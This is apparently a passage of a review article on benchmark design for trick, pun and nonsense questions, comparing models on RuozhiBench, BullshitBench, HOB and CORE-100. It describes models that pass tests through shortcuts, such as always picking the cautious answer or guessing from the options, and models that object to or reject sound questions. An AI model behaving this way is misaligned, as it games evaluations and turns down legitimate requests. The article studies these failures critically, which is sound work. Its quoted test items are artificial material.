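The evidence about unintended ambiguity is more convincing. Forty per cent of the questions concern actions that people often return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. People gave the keyed answer less often on these questions in the original data and in both new groups. The odds of the keyed answer were about 0.37 times as high as on other questions for people who couldn't reread, and about 0.19 times as high for people who could. If people had simply forgotten who kissed whom, rereading should have shrunk this effect. It didn't, which suggests that they were interpreting the question differently. Two of the weakest models, Bard and Gemini, also did worse on these questions.

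The reanalysis also found problems with how the models' replies were marked. In one case, the keyed answer was "yes" and Falcon's reply began "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly", but the original coders marked it wrong. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge the 840 longer replies, and overruled the original mark when at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. They changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which would raise the models' overall score by about 16 points.

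The new judges are not fully reliable, since the same study found that people often misread these questions. They reached 80% agreement that the original mark was right on 32.7% of the replies and that it was wrong on 29.1%. They fell short of 80% agreement on the remaining 38%. A test has a weak answer key if its graders can't agree on more than a third of the replies, whichever group is right about the models.

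Rakshit and colleagues also looked at Llama 2's internal probabilities rather than its text. The model assigned a higher probability to the keyed answer on all 40 questions, although it had given the right answer only about two thirds of the time in the original test. This suggests that the information was available to the model, but users see only the reply. In an earlier exchange about grammaticality, three of the original researchers (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that holding people and models to different standards overestimates AI performance. The same objection applies here, because nobody measured people's unspoken leanings.

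The dispute matters little in practice for current models. Both reasoning models answered every question correctly, although the questions and the original replies had been online for some time when the researchers ran the tests in December 2025.

### Asking instead of answering

A model that can't tell which reading the asker meant can ask for clarification. "Is the car with you?" would be a sensible reply to the car wash question and would show that the model had found the decisive detail, but a forced choice between "walk" and "drive" doesn't allow it.

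Su and Cardie (2026) report in *Knowing but Not Showing* that language models seldom ask clarifying questions. They tested ten models, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 or earlier, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models nearly always answered directly. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

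When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie attribute the difference to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. These recognition rates are less impressive than they sound because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which is another case of over-activation.

A model may also fail to ask for clarification because it knows only one of the possible answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes a question's *world ambiguity*, the number of right answers it has, from its *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a particular model can produce. The paper's example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", has a world ambiguity of at least two, because Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016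 film. If a model has never learned about the 1967 film, its model ambiguity may be one, and its failure to ask reflects a gap in knowledge.

They also define a clarification as valid if it leads to exactly one answer and that answer is a right answer to the original question. Two clarifications that lead to the same answer count as equivalent, however different their wording. For a question about who voiced the snake, "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" is valid, but "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is not, because its one answer doesn't answer the original question.

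These conditions help show where the two sides disagree about the car wash question, but they can't settle it. Adding "my car is in the driveway" makes the answer "drive", and adding "my car is already at the car wash" makes it "walk". The second clarification is valid only if "walk" is a correct answer to the original question, which is the point in dispute. Someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable, preferably by asking people.

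A benchmark that gives credit for clarifying questions also needs clear questions as controls, or a model could earn full marks by always asking. The Jungle Book question with and without the year would make a suitable pair, since asking is useful only when the year is missing. A benchmark can also avoid this problem by fixing the reading in advance. *DRInQ* (2026) does this by pairing a question such as "Don't you feel cold?" with a description of the situation and several candidate interpretations.

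### How instructions change the test

Test writers can also rule out some readings with a general instruction. In the standard prompt for SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions, the model is first told that it is an expert at reasoning and that "you always pick the most realistic answer", according to Epoch AI. Suppose a question describes a cook who drops five ice cubes into a hot frying pan, then three more, and asks how many whole cubes are there several minutes later. The answer would be eight if this were a school exercise in addition, but the realistic answer is none, because the cubes would have melted.

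The instruction to consider what would really happen makes the key fairer, because "eight" can no longer be defended by treating the question as arithmetic. But it also prompts reasoning that the question was partly meant to test. A high score then shows that a model can apply everyday knowledge when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted. Telling a model that a question is a brainteaser has a similar effect. A correct answer to the car wash question may then come from dropping the assumption that the asker is sincere, or just from more careful checking.

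Comparing scores with and without an instruction can show how much the instruction affects them. Rakshit and colleagues made a similar comparison using judgments of grammaticality. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.89 when they told it to respond as a linguist who studies language in use. When they told it to respond as a specialist in formal syntax, it agreed with the formal verdict on five of seven sentences. The model's score therefore depends on whose standard the prompt specifies.

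*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found an even larger effect when it tested two Claude models on images such as lines that look unequal but aren't. When asked about the physical fact, the models gave the answer suggested by the illusion 0.4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When asked about appearance, they gave that answer 71% to 89% of the time, even with the true answer stated in the prompt. "Which line looks longer?" is a question about appearance, so an answer key that marks the illusory answer wrong is grading it as a response to "Which line is longer?"

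## Contradictory jokes and nonsense questions

A reader usually has to settle on one meaning of an ambiguous question, but a pun works only if the reader sees two meanings at once. *Jokes Aside* (2026) draws on incongruity theory, one version of which treats a joke as a surprising premise that the punchline resolves in an unexpected way. One of the paper's examples is the question of why leather armour is best for sneaking. The traditional answer is that it's made of hide, a word that means both an animal's skin and to keep out of sight.

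The setup of a joke creates an expectation and the punchline breaks it, so a tester can ask a model to identify the conflict. For puns, the conflict can be stated exactly. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) describes a pun as two words and their two meanings. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the words are "sail" and "sale", and a full explanation gives both words and their meanings. For an absurd question, the model has to name the fact that contradicts the premise.

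Explaining a well-known joke is weak evidence of understanding, because the explanation may be in the training data along with the joke. Explanations can also sound better than they are. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a collection of jokes with explanations, added phonetic transcriptions after models made things up because they lacked information about how the words sounded. Whether a joke is funny is partly a matter of taste, so *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tests only whether models understand what a cartoon caption is joking about.

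A better test adds a version without the conflict. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) uses the joke "A grizzly kept talking to me and annoyed me. He was unbearable" and changes the last word to "intolerable", which keeps the meaning but removes the pun on "bear". Without special training, the paper's two models labelled jokes and non-jokes from several collections as "Funny" or "Not funny" with 40% to 56% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

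### Puns with the double meaning removed

Many puns follow a common pattern, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Zangari and Marcuzzo identified six such patterns in PunEval, a collection they had cleaned up for testing. Of the 173 test sentences with one of these patterns, 171 were puns, so a program could label nearly all of them correctly without detecting any double meaning.

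RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, seems to have learned shortcuts of this kind. After training on part of PunEval, it scored 92.5% on the test sentences. On two other sets, in which half the items were puns and half were puns edited to remove the wordplay, it scored 64.0% and 65.7%. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "pun" answers that are right) with recall (the share of puns that the model finds):

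F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the two balanced sets, a program that always answered "pun" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. RoBERTa did slightly worse than that. GPT-4o reached 86.9% and 83.3% with its best prompts, so it could detect many of the edits.

Zangari and Marcuzzo then built two harder tests. The first has 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each of the six patterns. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but the same sentence ending in "became chaotic" is not. GPT-4o found 88% of the puns, but its precision implies that it also labelled about 22% of the non-puns as puns. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found 98% of the puns but mislabelled about 43% of the non-puns.

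The second test, PunBreak, takes 200 puns and spoils each one in four ways. The table shows what happens to "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on".

| New ending | How it relates to the pun |
|---|---|
| wyvern | Similar in meaning to "dragon" |
| prolong | Similar in meaning to "drag on" |
| brag gone | Sounds like "drag on" |
| tick | Random word |

The answer key lists all four as non-puns. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models overall, rejected 59% of the sentences of the "prolong" type but only 33% of the "brag gone" type. On a control set of 100 random sentences, the models were right more than 80% of the time, so they weren't calling everything a pun.

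Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models "fix" the spoiled pun and then judge the repaired version. They also had five native English speakers examine 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66 of them, the sentence didn't support a meaning that GPT-4o claimed to find. In 50, the two words weren't similar enough in sound or spelling to make a pun.

Some of the spoiled puns are poor controls, though. "Brag gone" sounds enough like "drag on" that a person might recover the original joke and call the sentence a bad pun. "Wyvern" could pass as a joke about the dragon pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that some altered sentences may be accidental puns. "Prolong" is a better control because it states the plain meaning and removes the play on "dragon". GPT-4o still got 41% of such sentences wrong.

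Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on puns that combine a picture with a caption. In one, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". A control shows two affectionate apples with a caption of the same form, which doesn't suggest "pair". The benchmark has 445 puns and 890 non-puns. The results below are for puns on words that sound alike. They show how models did first when they only had to say whether the item was a pun, and then when they also had to name the two words and their meanings.

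| Model | Puns accepted | Non-puns rejected | Puns accepted, with explanation | Non-puns rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.3% | 37.9% | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 26.8% | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 13.4% | 96.9% | 35.3% |

Without the controls, all three models would appear to understand nearly every pun. Requiring an explanation made them reject many more non-puns, although GPT-5.1 also missed more real puns. One possible reason is that the simple question didn't define a pun. Fruit holding hands above a caption is obviously meant to be funny, and a model might loosely call any such picture a pun until it has to name the two words.

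Xu and colleagues also asked the models whether each item was *not* a pun. Most of the proprietary models recognised about as many real puns with this wording. LLaVA-v1.6, an older open model, mostly agreed with the question, so it recognised 96.9% of the sound-alike puns when asked if they were puns and less than 5% when asked if they were not.

### RuozhiBench and the cash machine

The Chinese forum Ruozhiba, whose name roughly means "moron forum", is known for questions that sound reasonable at first but rest on absurd reasoning. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RuozhiBench*, turned 677 of them into a benchmark:

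1. *Filtering*: from about 86,000 forum entries, a text search extracted over 8,000 questions. Three annotators cut these to 820 by removing those that were potentially harmful or depended heavily on Chinese culture.
2. *Selection for translation*: the annotators dropped questions whose logic would not survive in English, leaving 677.
3. *Translation*: Google Translate produced a first version, and people rewrote 319 of the questions to preserve the trap.
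4. *Explanation*: GPT-4o drafted a short account of what is wrong with each question, and people corrected it.

In one question, someone has noticed that a cash machine pays out after taking a bank card. They have swallowed several cards without producing any money, and ask whether their technique is wrong. The original post mentioned only the swallowed cards. The rewritten version adds the cash machine, so English readers can see why the person expected money and get the joke.

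The joke relies on "card goes in, cash comes out" as a general rule and leaves out the steps in between. The machine reads the card, checks the account and pays from a store of banknotes, none of which a stomach can do. The closing question is phrased like a request for technical help, so a model that follows the phrasing may suggest another technique. A grounded answer explains that no technique would work, and might add that anyone who has really swallowed bank cards needs a doctor.

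Zhai and colleagues also wrote normal versions of 342 questions, changing as little as possible. For example, an absurd question about cooling down by running, since running faster makes more wind, became one about cooling down by turning on the air conditioner. LLM judges gave higher ratings to answers to the normal questions, which suggests that the models struggled with the absurd reasoning and not just with the topics or the format. The headline scores cover only the absurd questions.

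### Open answers and two choices

In the open-answer form, three LLM judges read the explanation of the trap and rated each response from 0 to 4. In the multiple-choice form, the model saw two responses that earlier models had given, one rated much higher than the other where possible, and had to pick the better one. Zhai and colleagues tested both orders and adjusted the scores for guessing:

adjusted score = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

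The table shows five of the 16 models with reported scores.

| Model | Open answers (out of 100) | Two-choice accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.0 | 70.4% | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.8 | 78.5% | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4 | 76.6% | 53.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1 | 67.3% | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.7 | 50.0% | 0.0 |

Scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.909 across all the models, but the rankings differed near the top, where Claude 3 Haiku fell from first place to ninth. The open form requires a model to notice the absurdity and mention it without a hint. In the two-choice form, one of the options may already point out the problem, so the model only has to recognise a good objection. The order of the options also matters. Qwen2.5 0.5B always picked the first one, and the adjustment correctly reduced its score to zero.

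The open-answer scores depend heavily on the judges. Zhai and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were on average two points, or half the scale, lower than Llama 3.3's. On about half of the responses, the two judges' average ratings differed by at least two points. The multiple-choice form has the same problem because it uses the same ratings to determine which response counts as better.

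The abstract describes Claude 3 Haiku's average rating of 62 as "62% accuracy" and compares it with a human score of more than 90%. The main text describes no test of people that could have produced that human score. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Any newer results would need to be checked for contamination, since some Chinese developers had already used posts from the forum as training data.

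### BullshitBench

BullshitBench uses professional jargon instead of jokes. Peter Gostev of Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, created it by writing 100 questions that sound technical but have no valid answer. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. One example, quoted in Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, is about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases. "Pyloric" refers to the passage from the stomach to the small intestine and has no meaning for databases.

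Three LLM judges sort each response into one of three grades. It is green if it clearly rejects the premise, amber if it raises doubts but still engages with the premise, and red if it accepts the nonsense. Arena's results from early 2026 include these:

| Model | Green responses |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
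| o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |

Gostev's project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added the chat version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The model gave 34 green, 39 amber and 27 red responses. Some leading models therefore still had much room to improve on the benchmark in the first half of 2026, although Claude had little.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a program that replied "This question is based on an invented concept" to everything would get a perfect score. A fair control for the pyloric question would ask how many connections a database should keep open under heavy load. Its wording is just as technical, but an engineer could answer it.

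*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) describes models trained to object to claims that lacked sufficient evidence. One model, trained on deliberately mismatched examples, rejected 91.1% of well-founded claims, while a properly trained one rejected 1.1%. A test containing only unsupported claims could not have revealed this difference. The BullshitBench results don't indicate that Claude rejects sensible questions at anything like that rate, but they can't rule out that part of Claude's lead comes from a greater readiness to object.

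### Why more reasoning doesn't reliably help

Arena found that reasoning did not reliably help models catch nonsense, and reports that it made several model families worse. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a blog critique named after the benchmark, compared 25 pairs of lower and higher reasoning settings. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. The average effects were small. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 2, Anthropic's models gained 0.043 points and OpenAI's lost 0.088.

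Arena attributes this to reasoning training, which rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they put the extra effort into building an answer. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of 20 models on questions that include false premises and unknown answers, supports this idea. It found that reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

Orbis suggests response length as an explanation. Outside the Claude family, reasoning made responses longer, and the grading instructions penalise a response that gives more weight to answering the question than to objecting to it. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379. Squared, that means the change in length accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the change in score.

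Gemini 3 Pro's two responses to a legal question illustrate the disagreement about what reasoning does. Without reasoning, the model began by stating that there was "zero attributable elasticity", and it got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", answered it with theories from psychology, and got zero. The judges had good reason to fail the second response, because the passages Orbis quotes from it don't mention that the concept in the question is invented. Orbis, however, considers that response evidence of deeper understanding.

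### Noticing the nonsense without refusing it

A response can point out that a term is nonsense and still answer the question. Asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response a zero. The grading instructions require a zero for a response that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers.

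Orbis searched the red responses for explicit signs of detection, such as "not a real concept", and found them in 194 of 3,242, or 6%. Moving these responses to amber would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.428 to 0.483 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The rule is harsh on some responses, but relaxing it for them would barely narrow the gap between the companies.

There is also a good argument for the strict rule, as Orbis concedes. If someone asks about an invented medical concept, an answer that briefly expresses doubt and then gives detailed instructions could leave that person with a dangerous belief. The benchmark reasonably measures whether a model warns its users clearly, but the result is labeled a "detection rate" in its charts, which suggests that a low-scoring model failed to notice the nonsense.

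### Playing along with the joke

Another joke may be a better response to a joke than correcting its premise. A friend who heard the cash machine question might reply, "Did you remember to enter your PIN?" Grice's cooperative principle would support this reply, since a person who tells a joke usually wants a joke back rather than a correction. An LLM judge would compare the reply with an explanation that swallowing cards doesn't produce cash, and would probably give it a low rating for lacking that correction.

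A grader who gives credit for every objection could also reward models for missing the point. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) collects "nonsense with depth", remarks that sound like nonsense but carry an implied meaning. The models tested often mistook these for shallow nonsense.

But a playful reply isn't good evidence of understanding either. A model might also ask about the PIN because it misread the cash machine question as a real request for technical help. Odd answers aren't always jokes, either. One question in RuozhiBench is why a cow's tongue also tastes the person who is eating it. GPT-4o mentioned that the cow's tongue was no longer alive, but still concluded that the two tongues were tasting each other. The answer wasn't grounded, because this decisive detail didn't change its conclusion.

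A grader could put playful replies in a separate category and follow up with a serious question, such as whether swallowing a card could ever produce money. A model that was only joking should say no. Playing along is harder to defend on BullshitBench, because a question about a medical protocol or a board resolution has no sign of being a joke, and the person asking might act on the answer.

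## Right answers given for the wrong reason

A program could pass BullshitBench and some other trick-question benchmarks by always giving the same reply. A benchmark has this weakness if its right answers share some feature that a model can use instead of considering the situation in the question.

In questions like the car wash one, the right answer is usually the more cautious or laborious option, such as taking the car along. A model that always prefers this option will pass without considering where the car is. A model might also treat every odd question as a trick. Fascendini and colleagues found that models used trick-style reasoning on 49.7% of the altered riddles, which contain no trick. On a multiple-choice test, the wording of the options can also reveal the answer.

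### Hiding the question

In a *partial-input test*, a researcher removes something a model should need, such as the question, and checks whether the model can still find the answer. The method comes from natural language inference, the task used in AmbiEnt, where a model labels a hypothesis true, false or open given a premise. In 2018, researchers trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers got about 67% of the labels right on the SNLI test set, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would give about 33%. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as using "not" more often when contradicting the premise.

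The equivalent for a multiple-choice test is to show a language model only the options. According to *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), if the options contain no clues, the model should do about as well as a program that always picks the most common answer letter.

A model can often guess the right answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception, without seeing the questions. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. The blogger TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that eliminating such options and looking for the odd one out could score 79.6% with the question hidden. A program that tried this got about two thirds right.

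TruthfulQA's creators responded with a two-option version. According to their post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they matched the wrong answer to the right one in format and length where possible. Even so, the right answer could often be identified without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options alone, and it picked the right one in 83% of new cases. Namjoo and colleagues reached 68.9% without a language model, using only six features such as an answer's length and its number of negations.

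Negation was the most useful clue. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because correcting a misconception often means denying it. Any trick-question benchmark could have a similar imbalance, because its creators choose questions whose right answers contradict an expectation.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the answer pairs that contributed most to it. On the 476 of 790 pairs they kept, the six features gave only 52.2% accuracy. Adding more wrong options is less reliable. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added options. Chandak and colleagues' options-only model scored 39% on the original test and 41% on MMLU-Pro, although the score from guessing fell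 from 25% to 10%.

These results show that shortcuts exist, but as Chandak and colleagues point out, a model that can see the question may not use them. Doing well without the question also doesn't always mean a model used a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options and read samples of their written reasoning. Some of it was superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to guess the missing question. On a school science test, these guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Contamination may have helped, but working out a question from its possible answers also takes knowledge and reasoning.

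### HANS and the cases where a shortcut fails

To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, a researcher needs questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote templates that generated HANS, a set of 30,000 natural language inference tests built for this purpose. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right by noticing that every word of the second sentence is also in the first. The shortcut fails if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words still match but the second sentence no longer follows.

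HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One is to treat any unbroken stretch of the premise as true, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would mean that the actor danced. The other is to treat every complete clause as true, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would mean that the artist slept. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its items, so a model that always answered "this follows" would score 50%.

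The four models tested on HANS were nearly always right when the conclusion followed, but mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. One of them was BERT, then among the best models, which had scored 84% on the ordinary test for its training set, MNLI. Training had done little to discourage the shortcuts, since 2,158 of the MNLI training examples supported the word-matching shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether or not the conclusion followed.

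Adding HANS-like examples to the training data removed most of the errors. But when McCoy and colleagues left out the passive sentences whose conclusions do follow, BERT got every sentence of that kind wrong. It had probably learned that a conclusion never follows from a passive sentence, the opposite of its original shortcut. Current models could make the same kind of mistake on the car wash question. A model that has learned to answer "drive" may give that answer even when the car is already at the car wash.

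### Scoring both halves of a pair

*The Model Says Walk*, the 2026 study that compared trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, also tests unstated requirements with matched pairs of questions. In the first question of a pair, a requirement rules out the likely answer. In the second, a changed fact removes that requirement. For example, a person who wants a car washed should drive if the car is at home but can walk if it is already at the car wash. A model that answers "drive" both times, as if the requirement still applied, gets only the first question right.

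Two numbers describe a model's behaviour:

- p_A is how often it gives the constraint-respecting answer when the constraint applies (A stands for "active").
- p_R is how often it gives that same answer when the constraint has been removed.

A benchmark without pairs reports only p_A. The shortfall, 1 − p_A, is *under-activation*, or missing a constraint that applies, while p_R measures over-activation. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two rates:

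S = p_A − p_R

The model is right with probability p_A in one half and 1 − p_R in the other. Averaging these gives its paired accuracy:

paired accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from p_A shows how much the ordinary score overstates the paired one:

p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

The overstatement is therefore half the difference between over-activation and under-activation.

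For Claude Opus 4.6, p_A was 1.00 and p_R was 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a paired accuracy of 0.91. The ordinary score of 1.00 therefore overstated its performance by 0.09.

A model that always picks the cautious answer has a p_A and a p_R of 1. Its ordinary score is perfect, but its selectivity is 0 and its paired accuracy is 0.50, no better than chance. A model that always recommends walking has the same selectivity and paired accuracy, but its ordinary score is 0. The ordinary score therefore places the two models at opposite extremes, even though neither model's answers depend on the facts.

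Selectivity measures grounding almost directly, but it only rules out a fixed preference. If the edited words suggest an answer, as "vegetarians" suggested "cabbages" to GPT-3, a model could switch answers at the right time without understanding why.

### What the distance sweeps revealed

The researchers began with a closer look at how distance and the need for the car combine. They gave seven open models a question and compared the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the immediate answer:

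s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable. A positive score favours walking, and every additional 2.3 points multiplies the odds of that answer by ten. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for washing a car and for buying coffee.

If a model fully took the car into account, its car wash curve would be roughly flat and below zero, because distance makes no difference when the car has to come along. If it ignored the car, the curve would be the same as for coffee. The actual curves sloped like the coffee curves, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, but were lower. The goal of washing the car made driving more probable, but distance still influenced the choice. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched from walking to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

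Six of the seven models preferred walking in every phrasing of the original question, which put the car wash 100 metres away. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings, so an ordinary test would suggest that it had noticed the requirement. Its curve is easier to interpret next to that of its smaller sibling:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift over all distances |
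|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

The need for the car shifted both models towards driving by a similar amount, but they differed mainly in where they started. For coffee 10 metres away, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking by about 100 to 1 and GPT-OSS-120B by only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift was enough to make the larger model answer "drive". Its correct answers therefore depended heavily on its preference for walking being weak. When the errand was replacing a flat tire, the average shift was only 0.5, and GPT-OSS-120B got two of the six phrasings wrong.

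A sloping curve doesn't always lead to mistakes. In a similar test, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price, although price still affected their scores. These scores describe only a model's immediate inclination, because the researchers measured them before the model could write out any reasoning.

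### HOB and its mismatched pairs

The researchers' larger test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts that combine misleading cues, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of unstated requirement. For example, an object may have to be present, or a shop may have to offer the service. Each of the fourteen models answered every prompt ten times.

The models averaged 84.2% on the basic questions with a constraint. They scored lowest, at 61.5%, on questions that required an object to be present, compared with 82% to 93% for the other requirements. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered every phrasing of the car wash question correctly in the sweeps, scored 31.7% on the object-presence questions. Stronger cues also lowered accuracy. On 19 scenarios with several versions, the average was 84.3% with a weak cue and 70.0% with a strong one.

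Accuracy on the versions without a constraint was lower, at 73.9%, which suggests over-activation. But these versions often changed much more than the constraint. In one pair, getting the car washed before a road trip became going to the car wash counter to buy a gift card for a friend's birthday. A model could therefore change its answer because of the gift card, the birthday or the missing road trip.

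The researchers audited 100 pairs and found only 4 that were minimal, meaning the two versions differed in length by at most two words and were at least 80% similar in their characters. The average difference in length was 10.2 words. HOB covers a wide range of mistakes, but it can't show whether a single fact changes a model's answer.

### How CORE-100 was validated

CORE-100 is a set of 100 scenarios with minimal pairs. Each edit changes one fact but keeps the goal and the two possible actions the same. The order of the options varies so that the cautious one isn't always first.

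Twenty people rated the scenarios, with five ratings for each version. Within a round, nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. At least four of the five raters of each version had to prefer the constraint-respecting action if the constraint applied, or the other action if it didn't. Two more people checked each pair and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

Of 141 candidates, 41 were left out. Some relied on a requirement that wasn't real. One wrongly assumed that household bleach can't chlorinate a pool. Another assumed that a jewelry store wouldn't replace a watch battery, though many do. Without human ratings, a model could have lost marks for knowing these facts.

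### Results and the changed ranking

Ten models answered every version seven times in July 2026. The table orders them by selectivity, which gives the same ranking as paired accuracy.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by p_A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2 (tied) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2 (tied) |
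| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 |

The ordinary score was 4 to 11 points higher than paired accuracy for every model. Under paired accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell behind Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the constraint-respecting answer with or without the constraint, so its correct answers in those scenarios weren't based on the constraint.

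Under-activation was concentrated in scenarios where an object has to be present, as at the car wash. The average p_A was 0.73 for these and at least 0.92 for every other type. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these scenarios right, but GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting action only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout only 28%. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, an average of only 46% of responses were "drive". Over-activation, by contrast, was similar for all five types, with an average p_R between 0.19 and 0.28.

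CORE-100 also has versions that state the constraint and versions that add an irrelevant clause of similar length. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points compared with the irrelevant clause, which had almost no effect on any model. The improvement must have come from the meaning of the added words rather than the extra text.

Paired accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but people might not consider them equally serious. Driving 50 metres for no reason wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash without the car means the car doesn't get washed. Someone choosing a model for practical advice might therefore want to look at p_A and p_R separately.

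### The human reference

The human raters had a selectivity (p_A − p_R) of 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.876. The human figure is too high, however, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so the figure could not have been below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

New raters would probably disagree somewhat more on the same 100 scenarios, so the best models' lead over people may be larger than reported. The raters were also trained, and over several rounds they sometimes saw revised versions of earlier scenarios. A separate group of people would provide a fairer comparison.

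### Prompts that looked like fixes

Jo's instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car wash question correctly much more often, but Jo didn't test a version in which walking was right. The instruction might have made the model take the car's location into account, or it might have made "drive" more likely even when walking was right.

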